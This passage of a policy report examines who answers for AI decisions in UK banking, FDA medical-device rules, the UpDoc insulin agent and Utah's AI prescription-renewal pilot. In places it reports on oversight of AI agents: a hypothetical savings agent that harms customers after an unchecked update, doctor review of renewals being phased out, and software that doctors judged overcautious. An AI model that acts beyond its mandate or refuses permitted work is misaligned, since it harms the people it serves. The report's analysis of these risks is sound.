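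One night the supplier updates the model. The new version misreads the bank's product terms and treats accounts that require 90 days' notice for withdrawals as instant-access accounts. By morning the agent has moved money that 4,000 customers need for rent and bills into these accounts. Overdraft charges and missed-payment fees cost the customers an average of £65 each, or £260,000 in total.

Mills had raised almost the same problem earlier in the year. According to the blog Burning Cost (2026), he asked, without answering, what reasonable steps mean when a firm's pricing model includes components from elsewhere and "updates on a schedule you did not approve".

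The losses alone don't make any manager guilty, because the bank must first have broken a rule. The obvious candidate is the Consumer Duty, a set of FCA rules that require firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. If the bank let a supplier change the agent without checking the result, it may well have breached the Duty.

Several managers could then be held responsible. The head of retail banking answers for savings. Addleshaw Goddard expects many firms to look to the senior manager for operations, whose area normally includes technology. If SS1/23 applies to the bank, another manager may answer for model risk. The Statements of Responsibilities should show who was responsible for what, and if those responsibilities overlap, the regulator can pursue more than one person.

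Nobody would expect a manager to foresee this particular mistake. But anyone in charge of such a service should know that suppliers update their models and that an update can change how an agent behaves. A reasonable manager would probably have made sure that the bank:

- negotiated advance notice of updates, or the right to stay on the old version until it had tested the new one;
- ran a fixed set of test cases through each new version, including customers who need instant access to their money;
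- capped the amount that the agent could move in one night;
- set an alarm for unusual transfers, and gave somebody on the night shift the authority to stop the agent;
- had a plan for reversing transfers and compensating customers.

The manager would also need evidence from before the losses. The contract, the test results, a log of model versions, and a note of who accepted the supplier's terms and why would all help. A record of the agent's transfers shows what it did, but not whether anyone was in control of it.

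Suppose the head of retail banking has all this in place. The tests miss the error, but the alarm sounds after 300 transfers and an employee stops the agent. The regulator would find it hard to prove that she should have done more. If she had instead accepted automatic updates without asking what they involved, and learned of the problem from customers' complaints, her position would look much like Abarca's.

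A manager who took reasonable steps therefore escapes punishment even if customers lost money. This partly answers Matthias's objection that it is unjust to blame people for machines they could not predict. But it also means there may be nobody to blame personally, and the customers have to seek compensation from the bank.

Small firms have a harder time because a building society cannot dictate terms to a large AI company. Mills nonetheless says that firms and individuals remain accountable even when changes to a model are outside their direct control. The FCA has warned of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). If a supplier refuses to give notice of updates or to keep an old version running, the reasonable step may be to stop the agent from moving money by itself.

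### More guidance, a head of AI, or neither

*FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026) reports that in January 2026 lawyers were calling on the FCA to clarify when senior managers would be liable for AI failures. That month Parliament's Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, also asked the FCA for guidance by the end of the year on the level of assurance the regulator expects from senior managers over harm caused by AI. The software vendor Aveni notes that the Committee's report quotes the FCA's David Geale as saying that individuals are "on the hook" for such harm. Managers knew that they were responsible, but not how much checking would be enough.

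Regulators could also require a senior manager specifically for AI. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the FCA and the PRA told the Committee no such role was needed. They have a point, because firms use AI in lending, savings and complaints, and every other manager could end up blaming the head of AI. But SS1/23 already assigns model risk to a specific senior manager without relieving the others of their duties, so a dedicated AI role need not weaken those duties.

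Many in the industry have been content with the existing duties. In 2023, when few firms had AI agents, the Bank of England's *FS2/23* reported that respondents to an earlier consultation considered firms' governance structures and the SM&CR sufficient for the risks of AI. BCLP's *AI Regulation in Financial Services* recounts that the FCA told the Treasury Committee its approach was technology-neutral and relied on existing frameworks. The industry body TheCityUK found that some of its members wanted non-binding examples based on realistic scenarios, while others wanted clarification only where there was evidence of a problem.

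On 19 October, ahead of the Committee's deadline, the FCA published its promised examples in *AI in financial services* (2026). The publication draws on supervision, contact with industry and the FCA's own testing programmes, and covers the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. According to a press release in Wraight's *Data Quality for AI Governance* (2026), the FCA found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. Lawyers expect tougher supervision and enforcement because the regulator detected failings at more than 200 firms, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*.

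The FCA's published findings have not settled the argument. In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle complains that they do little to clarify what the regulator expects. Examples of good practice can show a manager what careful firms do, but they are less helpful for finding the minimum that counts as reasonable, which is roughly what the Committee had asked about.

### Plans to lighten the regime

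In July 2025 the Treasury, the FCA and the PRA proposed reforms to make the regime less of a burden, and the regulators planned to make the first rule changes in 2026. If a senior manager left unexpectedly, the firm would have 12 weeks to apply for approval of a replacement, rather than 12 weeks to obtain it. Firms could also send the regulator revised Statements of Responsibilities every six months, instead of after each significant change. The Treasury also wanted to reduce the number of roles that need a regulator's approval in advance.

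None of these proposals removes the duty to take reasonable steps. Mainly, the regulator would vet fewer people before they started their jobs, and this vetting is the part of the regime that most resembles a sign-off. The proposals could also complicate an investigation into the savings agent, because the regulator's copy of a statement might be several months old. The regulator would then have to rely on the bank's own records to find out who was responsible on the night of the update.

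## Medical device software: when a program needs the regulator's clearance and when a clinician's judgment is enough

In British finance, a named manager answers for a decision whichever program made it, but in American medicine the rules depend on whether a clinician can check the reasons for a program's advice before acting on it. If the clinician can, the law may rely on the clinician's judgment and not regulate the program. Otherwise the program is usually a medical device, and its maker needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) unless an exemption applies.

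Whether software counts as a medical device depends first on its intended use. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank, AI is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. The FDA doesn't usually regulate software for scheduling or billing. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress also excluded some software that advises on diagnosis and treatment from the definition of a device.

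### The four criteria

A program for clinicians falls outside the definition if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
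3. It supports a health care professional, or gives that professional recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, and its maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January and corrected on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets each criterion. The guidance is not binding, but the criteria are law.

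The first two criteria concern what goes into the program. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, while a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two. In one of its examples, a program is a device because it reads five successive heartbeat intervals from a monitor and recommends follow-up tests for a possible irregular rhythm. But if a professional has looked at the trace and written "atrial fibrillation" in the report, another program can use that written finding to list treatments without being a device.

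Under the third criterion, the program may offer a list of options, even a ranked one, but may not replace or direct the professional's judgment. "Professional" covers nurses, pharmacists and technologists as well as doctors.

The fourth criterion does the most to divide responsibility between maker and clinician. The FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed and validated the program, what information it needs, and how it applied its logic to the patient. The program should also flag missing or unexpected data for the clinician. One program in the guidance suggests follow-up after a mammogram, and its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It still fails the criterion because the doctor cannot tell which parts of the patient's record it used or which variables influenced its advice.

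The maker normally decides whether its program meets the criteria, so a program can reach hospitals without FDA review. The agency can later disagree. The health secretary can also bring an excluded program back under regulation, after notice and comment, if the program would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### One recommendation instead of a list

A program that gives one specific treatment or diagnosis fails the third criterion. If the regulator applied this strictly, the maker of a program that identifies the right antibiotic would have an incentive to add a second, worse one to the output to avoid regulation.

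The FDA now uses enforcement discretion, meaning it chooses not to enforce the device rules, for programs that recommend a single option when only one is clinically appropriate and that meet the other requirements. For example, it will not enforce the rules for a program that recommends a specific antibiotic to a doctor based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. It will regulate the program if it also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection. The FDA also considers urgency. It will regulate a program that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours, but not one that estimates a patient's long-term risk.

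Such a program is still legally a device, so the FDA could reverse its position without Congress. It is also unclear who decides that only one option is appropriate. In practice the maker will have to judge first. A language model asked for one answer will usually give one, even when a specialist would see three appropriate options.

The law firm Covington writes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that much of the previous policy survives, so it does not see the guidance as a fundamental deregulatory shift. That seems right for hospital alarms and image analysis, but the change could matter more for a chatbot that gives doctors a single answer.

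### Automation bias and the hurried doctor

The FDA says automation bias can lead a clinician to follow wrong advice, or to fail to act because the software gave no prompt. The agency expects the bias to grow when a decision is urgent, because the clinician has less time to consider other information. It therefore holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, so a sepsis alarm is a device even though it only alerts a doctor.

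But a doctor who has time to check may still not do so. The fourth criterion concerns what the software lets the doctor review, and the FDA says only that some developers may need to test usability. A developer doesn't have to show how often doctors catch the software's mistakes. The experiments on automation bias described in the section on health insurance denials give reason to doubt that the opportunity to check is enough.

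Language models make the criterion harder to apply. A model can explain its advice clearly and cite a guideline that the doctor can look up, but, as with the bank's credit-limit agent, the explanation may leave out what influenced the answer. A language model could meet the criterion if "the basis" of a recommendation means the medical evidence for it, but perhaps no current model does if it means the process that produced the recommendation. In its guidance, the FDA asks for both published sources and an account of how the logic applied to the patient, which partly supports each reading.

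### Taking the clinician away

Suppose a company sells three versions of a program that chooses an antibiotic for a bladder infection.

In the first version, the program recommends a drug to a doctor and shows the guideline behind the choice. The doctor agrees and signs the prescription. The FDA would probably not regulate this version, and the doctor's signature serves as the sign-off for the individual decision.

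The second version gives the same recommendation directly to the patient. It fails the third criterion, because the FDA treats software that supports or advises patients or caregivers as a device.

The third version, which sends the prescription to a pharmacy by itself, should be a device too, even though a pharmacist is a health care professional and will see the prescription. The pharmacist receives an order to fill, without the program's reasons or the patient's full record, and so can hardly review the decision independently.

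All three could run on the same code. Removing the clinician should bring the software under the FDA's authority, so the maker has to prove to the regulator what the doctor previously had to judge. But the FDA does not enforce its rules against some low-risk software for patients. States also regulate the practice of medicine, and Utah has let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions, as the next section explains.

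An agent may combine regulated and unregulated work. The FDA evaluates each function separately, so a hospital's agent could book appointments without FDA oversight but still need clearance to adjust a dose.

### Who signs for a device

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. It has authorised about 1,450 AI devices since 1995, most of them through a process called 510(k), according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. In a 510(k), the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. The highest-risk devices generally need premarket approval, which is more demanding.

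The maker's submission must include a statement that, to the best of the submitter's knowledge, the information is truthful and omits no material fact. An FDA official then signs the clearance letter. In its letter clearing an insulin program called UpDoc, the FDA (2025) told the maker that clearance did not mean the device complied with the agency's other requirements.

Those requirements include a quality system, the procedures a company uses to design, test, make and correct its products. Since 2 February 2026 the FDA's quality rule has incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers. Under the standard, top management must set a quality policy, provide the resources to carry it out and review the system at planned intervals. It must also appoint a member of management to report on how well the system works. Before introducing a design change, the company must review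 it, verify it, validate it where appropriate, and approve it.

These duties belong to the organisation, and the FDA does not approve the executives who carry them out. But under a doctrine the Supreme Court confirmed in 1975, prosecutors can convict a responsible corporate officer of a misdemeanour under the food, drug and device law without proving that the officer knew of the violation. An officer who was powerless to prevent the violation has a defence.

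The European Union comes closer to specifying who must sign off. Its Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to have at least one "person responsible for regulatory compliance". This person needs a relevant degree and one year of experience in device regulation or quality management. Without the degree, they need four years of such experience. A small company may use an outside expert who is permanently available to it.

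The responsible person must ensure that the company checks each device properly before release, keeps its technical file and declaration of conformity up to date, monitors products on the market and reports serious incidents. The regulation forbids the manufacturer to disadvantage this person for doing the job properly, which can mean delaying a launch. However, someone else can sign the declaration of conformity, and unlike a British senior manager, the responsible person does not need a regulator's approval before starting work.

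The EU also does not exempt software just because a doctor can review the reasons for its output. Under EU classification rules, software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions generally falls into a class that an outside body must assess. A program that meets the four criteria, and so needs no clearance in the United States, may therefore need a certificate in Germany.

### Approving changes before anyone has made them

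An American maker normally needs a new 510(k) if it makes a major change to a device's intended use, or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For software that changes every few weeks, this could mean constant submissions.

If the FDA approves a predetermined change control plan along with a device, the maker can introduce the changes described in the plan without returning to the agency. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the first such plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

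With such a plan, the FDA approves versions of a program before they exist. That approval is only as reliable as the plan's limits on changes and the tests each new version must pass. The law requires a new submission for any change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety. Someone inside the company must still approve changes within the plan, because the quality rule applies to them too.

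### UpDoc: a conversation around a dose calculator

UpDoc manages insulin for adults with type 2 diabetes. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025 (K253281) as substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an older insulin dose calculator. The law firm McGuireWoods reports that in June 2026 the company announced it as the first cleared software device to use patient-facing large language models.

The FDA's documents do not mention a language model. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* divides the cloud software into a "Conversation Service", also called the UpDoc Agent, and a "Clinical Service". Patients can speak or type to the agent to report their glucose readings, meals, symptoms and insulin use. The software then computes the dose from a treatment plan that a clinician has set in advance. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, by Innolitics,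 a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, finds the same division in a patent, where a language model conducts the conversation and a clinical algorithm contains the dosing logic. The patent does not prove how the finished product works, but it is consistent with the FDA's account.

The clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The clinician also decides how the program should respond to high or low glucose and to particular symptoms.

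Suppose a clinician starts a patient on 20 units of long-acting insulin each night. The plan adds 2 units every three days as long as the patient's average morning glucose is above 130 mg/dL, up to a maximum of 40 units. The patient tells the agent that her last three readings were 160, 170 and 165. The average is 165, so the program tells her to take 22 units.

The clinician approved the rule that produced the 22 units, and the FDA cleared the software that applies it, but no clinician approves the dose itself. The software initiates the decision within a mandate, somewhat like the British savings agent that moves money within a customer's limits. The patient still has to inject the insulin, but she may have no way to tell whether the dose is right.

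Unless the clinician specifies otherwise, the program limits each adjustment to 20% of the dose, or 4 units here. It can lower the dose daily, but repeated reductions trigger a review by the clinician. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the program locks and tells her to seek medical attention, without trying to diagnose the symptom.

An error in the conversation could still cause harm. Suppose the patient says "one fifteen" and the agent records 150. If this happens with every reading, the Clinical Service will correctly apply the clinician's rule to the wrong numbers and raise a dose that needed no increase. The 20% limit would not prevent this, because each step is only 2 units. The company tested the software, its cybersecurity and whether people could use it safely, but did no clinical testing. Neither the company's summary nor the FDA's gives an error rate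 for spoken readings.

UpDoc also has an approved change plan. The FDA's decision summary gives the number of change categories as six but lists five, and the company's summary also gives five. The five listed cover default settings, supported insulins, dosing features, the user interface and new ways of entering data. Each new version must pass all its automated tests and keep the dosing logic deterministic. Data imported from another source must exactly match what the patient would have entered by hand.

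These conditions are strict for the calculator but less clearly suited to the agent. The FDA's summary treats Spanish or Mandarin support as an interface enhancement, yet a language model may understand spoken numbers less reliably in one language than in another. The five categories also don't explicitly include replacing the language model itself. If a supplier replaced it, the company would presumably have to decide under its own procedures whether the change could significantly affect safety, and so whether to go back to the FDA.

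### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on some of these problems. The agency says on its web page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. The paper does not address whether the FDA has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses.

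The FDA suggests placing each function of a device on two axes, one for how independently the function acts and one for how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists four levels of independence. The examples of supervised and autonomous action below are adapted from those the firm takes from the FDA's paper.

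| Level | Example | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Informational, non-directive | Estimates the risk of a future heart attack | The patient or clinician |
| Informational, action-directing | Strongly urges the user to seek emergency care | The user, under the program's direction |
| Action-taking, supervised by a clinician | Starts a set of treatment orders | The program, with a clinician supervising |
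| Action-taking, fully autonomous | Prescribes an antibiotic | The program |

The second axis can outweigh the first. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat carries less risk than autonomously ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), advice on adjusting insulin ranks high even if the program only gives information. UpDoc would also rank high on that reading, despite its fixed rules and the clinician's plan.

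A maker could not lower a program's level just by adding "talk to your doctor". The FDA may rate functions for patients as more consequential, because patients often cannot check an answer. It would look at whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can drift into telling someone what to do. Excessive caution also counts as a failure, because a program that sends everyone to the emergency department does harm.

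To test such devices, the FDA borrows from how medicine assesses doctors. A device would first take benchmark tests, roughly equivalent to board exams. The maker would then confirm its performance in more realistic settings, which could range from old patient cases to a randomised trial. One group of tests, specific to agents, examines whether the agent plans within its safety limits, recognises its tools' errors and stops for a human before taking an irreversible action.

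Unlike a doctor, a program has no licence to lose, so exams cannot replace a maker or clinician who answers for the result.

In one of the most important of the paper's 26 questions, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device before launch if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy, strongly favours this because a study before launch tests one fixed version of the device, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. Innolitics has a commercial interest in easier clearance, but its point about fixed versions is sound. Under this approach, the first patients to use the device would bear more of the risk.

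The FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring, and how device makers should detect and respond to a supplier's updates to the underlying model. It suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models for device makers to cite in their submissions. Developers may have little reason to disclose much, and the FDA asks what would make these files useful.

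Covington points out that the agency does not explain which generative AI functions are devices, or how the two axes relate to the three existing device classes. The agency accepts that some agents may be devices and others not, and proposes no separate framework for agents.

### Does intended use fit a general-purpose model?

The FDA's authority depends on what a product is for, but a language model will answer questions about almost anything. Crowell & Moring report that the agency recognizes that open-ended inputs, variable outputs and frequent changes make it harder to limit a product's intended use. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency also doubts whether tests designed for bounded inputs and fixed outputs suit generative AI.

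Suppose one company sells a general chatbot and makes no medical claims for it, while a second puts the same model in an app and advertises it for insulin advice. Both products might give a patient the same dangerous answer, but only the app is clearly a medical device. The second company has to seek clearance because it was open about its product's medical purpose, while the first may reach far more patients without clearance.

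The FDA regulates finished products. In the paper, the agency writes that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". It would test the product as patients and clinicians encounter it, rather than the underlying model by itself. Innolitics advises makers to restrict what users can ask and what the program can answer, and the proposed benchmarks include attempts to push a program outside its scope. UpDoc shows that a maker can build a narrow product around a broad model, as long as the model does not choose the dose.

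This answer works well for products built for medicine but is less useful for general chatbots. For those, the FDA would have to look past the maker's label to what the product does, and Crowell & Moring warns companies that the agency seems inclined to do so. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but asks the FDA not to apply them to software that does not meet the legal definition of a device.

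Another reply is that most of the proposals need no new kind of law. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks those for testing before launch fit existing processes, while those for monitoring afterwards may need new authority. If so, the FDA could find it easier to relax its requirements before launch than to enforce the monitoring meant to compensate.

The paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to *GenAI*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing health care providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Under the four criteria, however, software escapes regulation largely because a clinician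 can evaluate its advice. If clinicians are poorly placed to evaluate generative AI, much of the generative software that now relies on their judgment should also need the FDA's clearance.

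## Utah's AI prescription renewals: a decision without a doctor's signature

In most of the United States, a doctor or another licensed prescriber must renew a patient's prescription when it runs out. Utah has agreed to let software renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs. The software belongs to Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service. No other state had approved such a system, according to *Utah Becomes First State to Approve AI System for Prescription Renewals* (Pennic, 2026). In August 2026 doctors were still checking every renewal, but the state's agreement lets the company drop that check in stages.

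### The rules Utah relaxed

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office runs a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies test products while officials suspend certain rules. The office can't suspend another agency's rules by itself, so the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses Utah's doctors, also had to consent. All three parties signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) in October 2025, although its title calls it a draft. The state announced the pilot in January 2026.

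Under the agreement, Doctronic's software may authorise a pharmacist to renew a Utah resident's existing prescription, and the division will not treat this as unlicensed practice. The division also relaxes some telehealth rules. For example, the software doesn't have to give patients a medical record of the encounter, although telehealth providers normally must.

One waiver protects doctors who work for Doctronic, whose names can still appear on renewals. The division won't discipline a doctor merely for being the "named prescriber", provided the doctor has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. A pharmacist may therefore receive a prescription in the name of a doctor who has never read it and doesn't answer to the licensing division for it. A doctor who phoned the patient to check would seem to lose the protection.

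Two state officials signed the agreement, but they didn't vouch for the software in the doctor's place. Under one clause, the agreement "does not constitute an endorsement or approval" of the company's use of AI.

### One renewal, from request to pharmacy

Suppose a woman in rural Utah has a week's supply of her blood pressure drug, lisinopril, and can't see a doctor until next month. She goes to Doctronic's website, confirms that she is in Utah, uploads her ID and a selfie, and pays a $4 fee, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026). The company must tell her that she is dealing with AI, how it will use her data and where she can complain.

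The patient photographs her pill bottle, and the software checks that the name on the label matches her ID. It then searches Surescripts, a national database of dispensed prescriptions, for anything more recent. If her own doctor has since changed the dose, a human doctor takes over the case.

Next the software asks whether the drug is working and whether she has had side effects, new illnesses or allergies. It checks her other medicines for interactions and asks about any laboratory tests she should have had. It then decides whether clinical guidelines support another 30, 60 or 90 days of the drug. It is not allowed to change the dose or start a new treatment.

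A licensed prescriber would normally sign at this point. Once Doctronic no longer needs a doctor's advance approval, its software will send the renewal straight to the patient's pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI system. The pharmacist can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors, but probably knows little about what the patient told the chatbot.

She can ask for a human doctor at any time. The software must also refer cases to one if they are complex, contain conflicting information or suggest a complication from the drug. Apart from requests by patients and pharmacists, these safeguards depend on the software detecting a problem.

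### How the doctor's check disappears

The agreement reduces human review in three phases.

| Phase | Renewals | Doctor's review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5–10% |

In phase 1, a human is in the loop. By phase 3, at least 90% of the renewals will never be seen by a doctor. Reviewing a monthly sample doesn't put a human on the loop either, because many patients will have taken the pills before the review.

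At launch, Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) put the number of advance reviews at 250 for each class of drug, but the agreement requires 250 patients in total. With that total and 192 drugs on the original list, doctors may never check a renewal of some less common drugs before the software starts to act alone, if patients ask mostly for the common ones. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, so that phase may also turn out weaker than the agreement requires.

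Doctronic must report to the state every month on renewals, refusals, complaints and how often doctors agree with the software. It must also report any harm it learns of. The agreement lists what to measure in each phase but sets no score the software must reach before it moves to the next phase. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says companies may propose safety benchmarks, but the office and the regulating agency must approve them.

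The agreement also does not expressly require the company to repeat phase 1 after changing the software. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where doctors found it too cautious. If the company did this, the doctors in phase 1 would have checked a more cautious version than the one that later renews prescriptions without them.

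### Who pays if a renewal does harm

The agreement doesn't limit an injured patient's right to sue Doctronic, and the company must cover any claims against the office or the division that arise from Doctronic's work. The agreement doesn't require malpractice insurance, but Medical Economics (2026) reports that Doctronic obtained it.

However, Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), published in May, proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for the pilot's renewals, about four months after the state let the software begin renewing prescriptions. Officials reasoned that the company was in effect exercising the clinical judgment that exposes doctors to malpractice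 claims. The state later listed changes to the terms among its improvements to the pilot.

### Access against safety

Utah defends the pilot mainly as a way to improve access to care. About 22% of its adults have no primary care provider, by one estimate the office cites, and new patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment. Doctronic also attributes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States to patients not taking their medicine as prescribed. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to "friction", which includes patients who can't afford their drugs. Faster renewals won't help those patients or people who forget their pills, so the pilot can address only a fraction of the deaths.

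State officials have a better argument when they compare the software with current practice. A Utah pharmacist can dispense a 30-day emergency refill of many drugs without a prescriber's approval. In busy clinics, a doctor who has never met the patient may work through a queue of renewals with little time for each, so the signature may reflect less review than the patient assumes.

Many doctors were unconvinced. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the office on 20 April that it had learned of the pilot only after launch, and asked for its immediate suspension. Its members argued that every renewal is a chance to adjust the dose, spot side effects or stop a drug that no longer helps. The board's chair, Alan Smith, later pointed to the blood thinners on the list, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The American Medical Association likewise warned that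 renewals "aren't routine checkboxes", according to Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials noted that the board's role was only advisory and that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch. They also argued that the program was already safe because a doctor approved every renewal. That argument applies to phase 1, but the board was worried about what would happen once doctors stopped approving renewals.

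The state acted on some of the clinical objections. In May the office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the program and requiring patients on certain blood thinners to see a doctor after about 90 days and twice a year after that. It also wanted Doctronic to encourage patients to share their regular doctor's records or book a free telehealth visit, though patients may decline both and still get a renewal.

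Officials justified this softer rule partly by saying that the pilot already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, along with controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics. But in the same memorandum they note that kidney tests are relevant to metformin and liver tests to statins, and the pilot covers both. They also concede that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats.

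### The first results

Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the first five months of cases. The software recommended renewal in 72% of them, and the first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor asked for more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. Either the first or the second found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

Out of 100 requests, then, the software would approve 72. The first doctor would question six or seven of these, and about two would remain in doubt after a second doctor's review. The 97% figure somewhat favors the software, because the second doctor saw only the cases the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the figure but not lower it. When the software declined to renew for clinical reasons, doctors agreed 69% of the time and otherwise thought it was too cautious.

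The American College of Physicians objects that agreement rates alone don't show that software is safe to use without a doctor. Two doctors working from the same chat can both miss something the patient never mentioned. The sample was also small. The state has since begun an independent review.

There was even less evidence at launch. State officials said the software matched doctors in more than 99% of cases. That figure apparently came from a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, which didn't test renewals. In that study, the software's treatment plan agreed with the doctor's in 99.2% of cases, but its leading diagnosis agreed in only 81%. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the program began.

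After about three months, the state knew of no serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. An outside security test found potential vulnerabilities, but officials thought these were unlikely to harm typical users.

### A doctor or a device?

American states license the people who practise medicine, and the FDA regulates medical products. Doctronic's software is a product that does part of a doctor's job, so both the states and the FDA could claim authority over it.

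Doctronic's executives regard the software as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Utah did not try to settle whether they are right. Its agreement leaves federal law in force and makes the company responsible for any federal permits it needs. The FDA had taken no public action when the pilot began, and in July the executives would not tell Perrone whether they had sought the agency's permission. An FDA spokesperson said then that the agency had authorised no AI chatbots, although it had cleared UpDoc, the conversational insulin program.

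Under the FDA's test, Doctronic's position looks as weak as that of the antibiotic program that sends prescriptions by itself. If a state could turn a device into a practitioner by waiving its licensing rules, any company could avoid federal review by finding a state willing to do so. But the FDA can choose not to enforce its rules, and Perrone reports that the agency plans a hands-off approach under the current administration. That leaves the Utah agreement as the main check on the software before it reaches patients.

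*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article in JAMA Health Forum, says the pilot has meaningful safeguards. It also says that the evidence from before launch was limited and that questions of accountability remain unresolved, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

### From renewals to first prescriptions

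Utah now also lets a second company, Legion, renew some psychiatric prescriptions. In October, the state allowed Nolla Health's AI to write initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The pilot lasts a year and covers only mild to moderate cases (TechSpot, 2026, *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients*). Intermountain and University of Utah Health have also joined the state's experiment (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

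New proposals must now go through outside clinical and technical vetting, and the AI office has formed a working group with the medical board. Doctronic's original agreement ran for 12 months, to late October, and could be extended once by up to a year. The state does not seem to have announced whether it granted the extension. The company has talked to regulators in Arizona. Texas and Wyoming have similar schemes for waiving rules.

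### Licensing software as states license doctors

Because the waivers are temporary, some people want to license clinical AI. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to do so, many based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI. Bressman is more cautious but thinks AI prescribers should meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. He compares the present to the early twentieth century, before American medicine had agreed on national benchmarks for training and licensing.

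Utah is considering a system in which the FDA would evaluate an AI's training, the state would monitor the AI through a "digital residency", and the licensing division would then police it as it polices doctors, according to *Healthcare AI*, the state's slides for the medical board. Doctronic's three phases already look rather like a residency. The proposed system would create a licence that the state could suspend after complaints, without waiting for a patient to sue.

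The comparison with doctors fails in three ways. A company can replace its model after it passes an exam, so regulators would have to decide which updates need a new one. Exams are also designed for people. A student who can answer hard questions about heart drugs can be trusted to notice that a patient has given two different ages, but a program that answers the same questions might miss this. Finally, a faulty update could affect everyone who uses the program that day, whereas a careless doctor endangers only his or her own patients.

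A company that lost its licence might return with a slightly different product, unless the law also held a named person at the company responsible. The Utah proposal would also depend on the FDA, which has so far shown little interest in examining AI prescribers.

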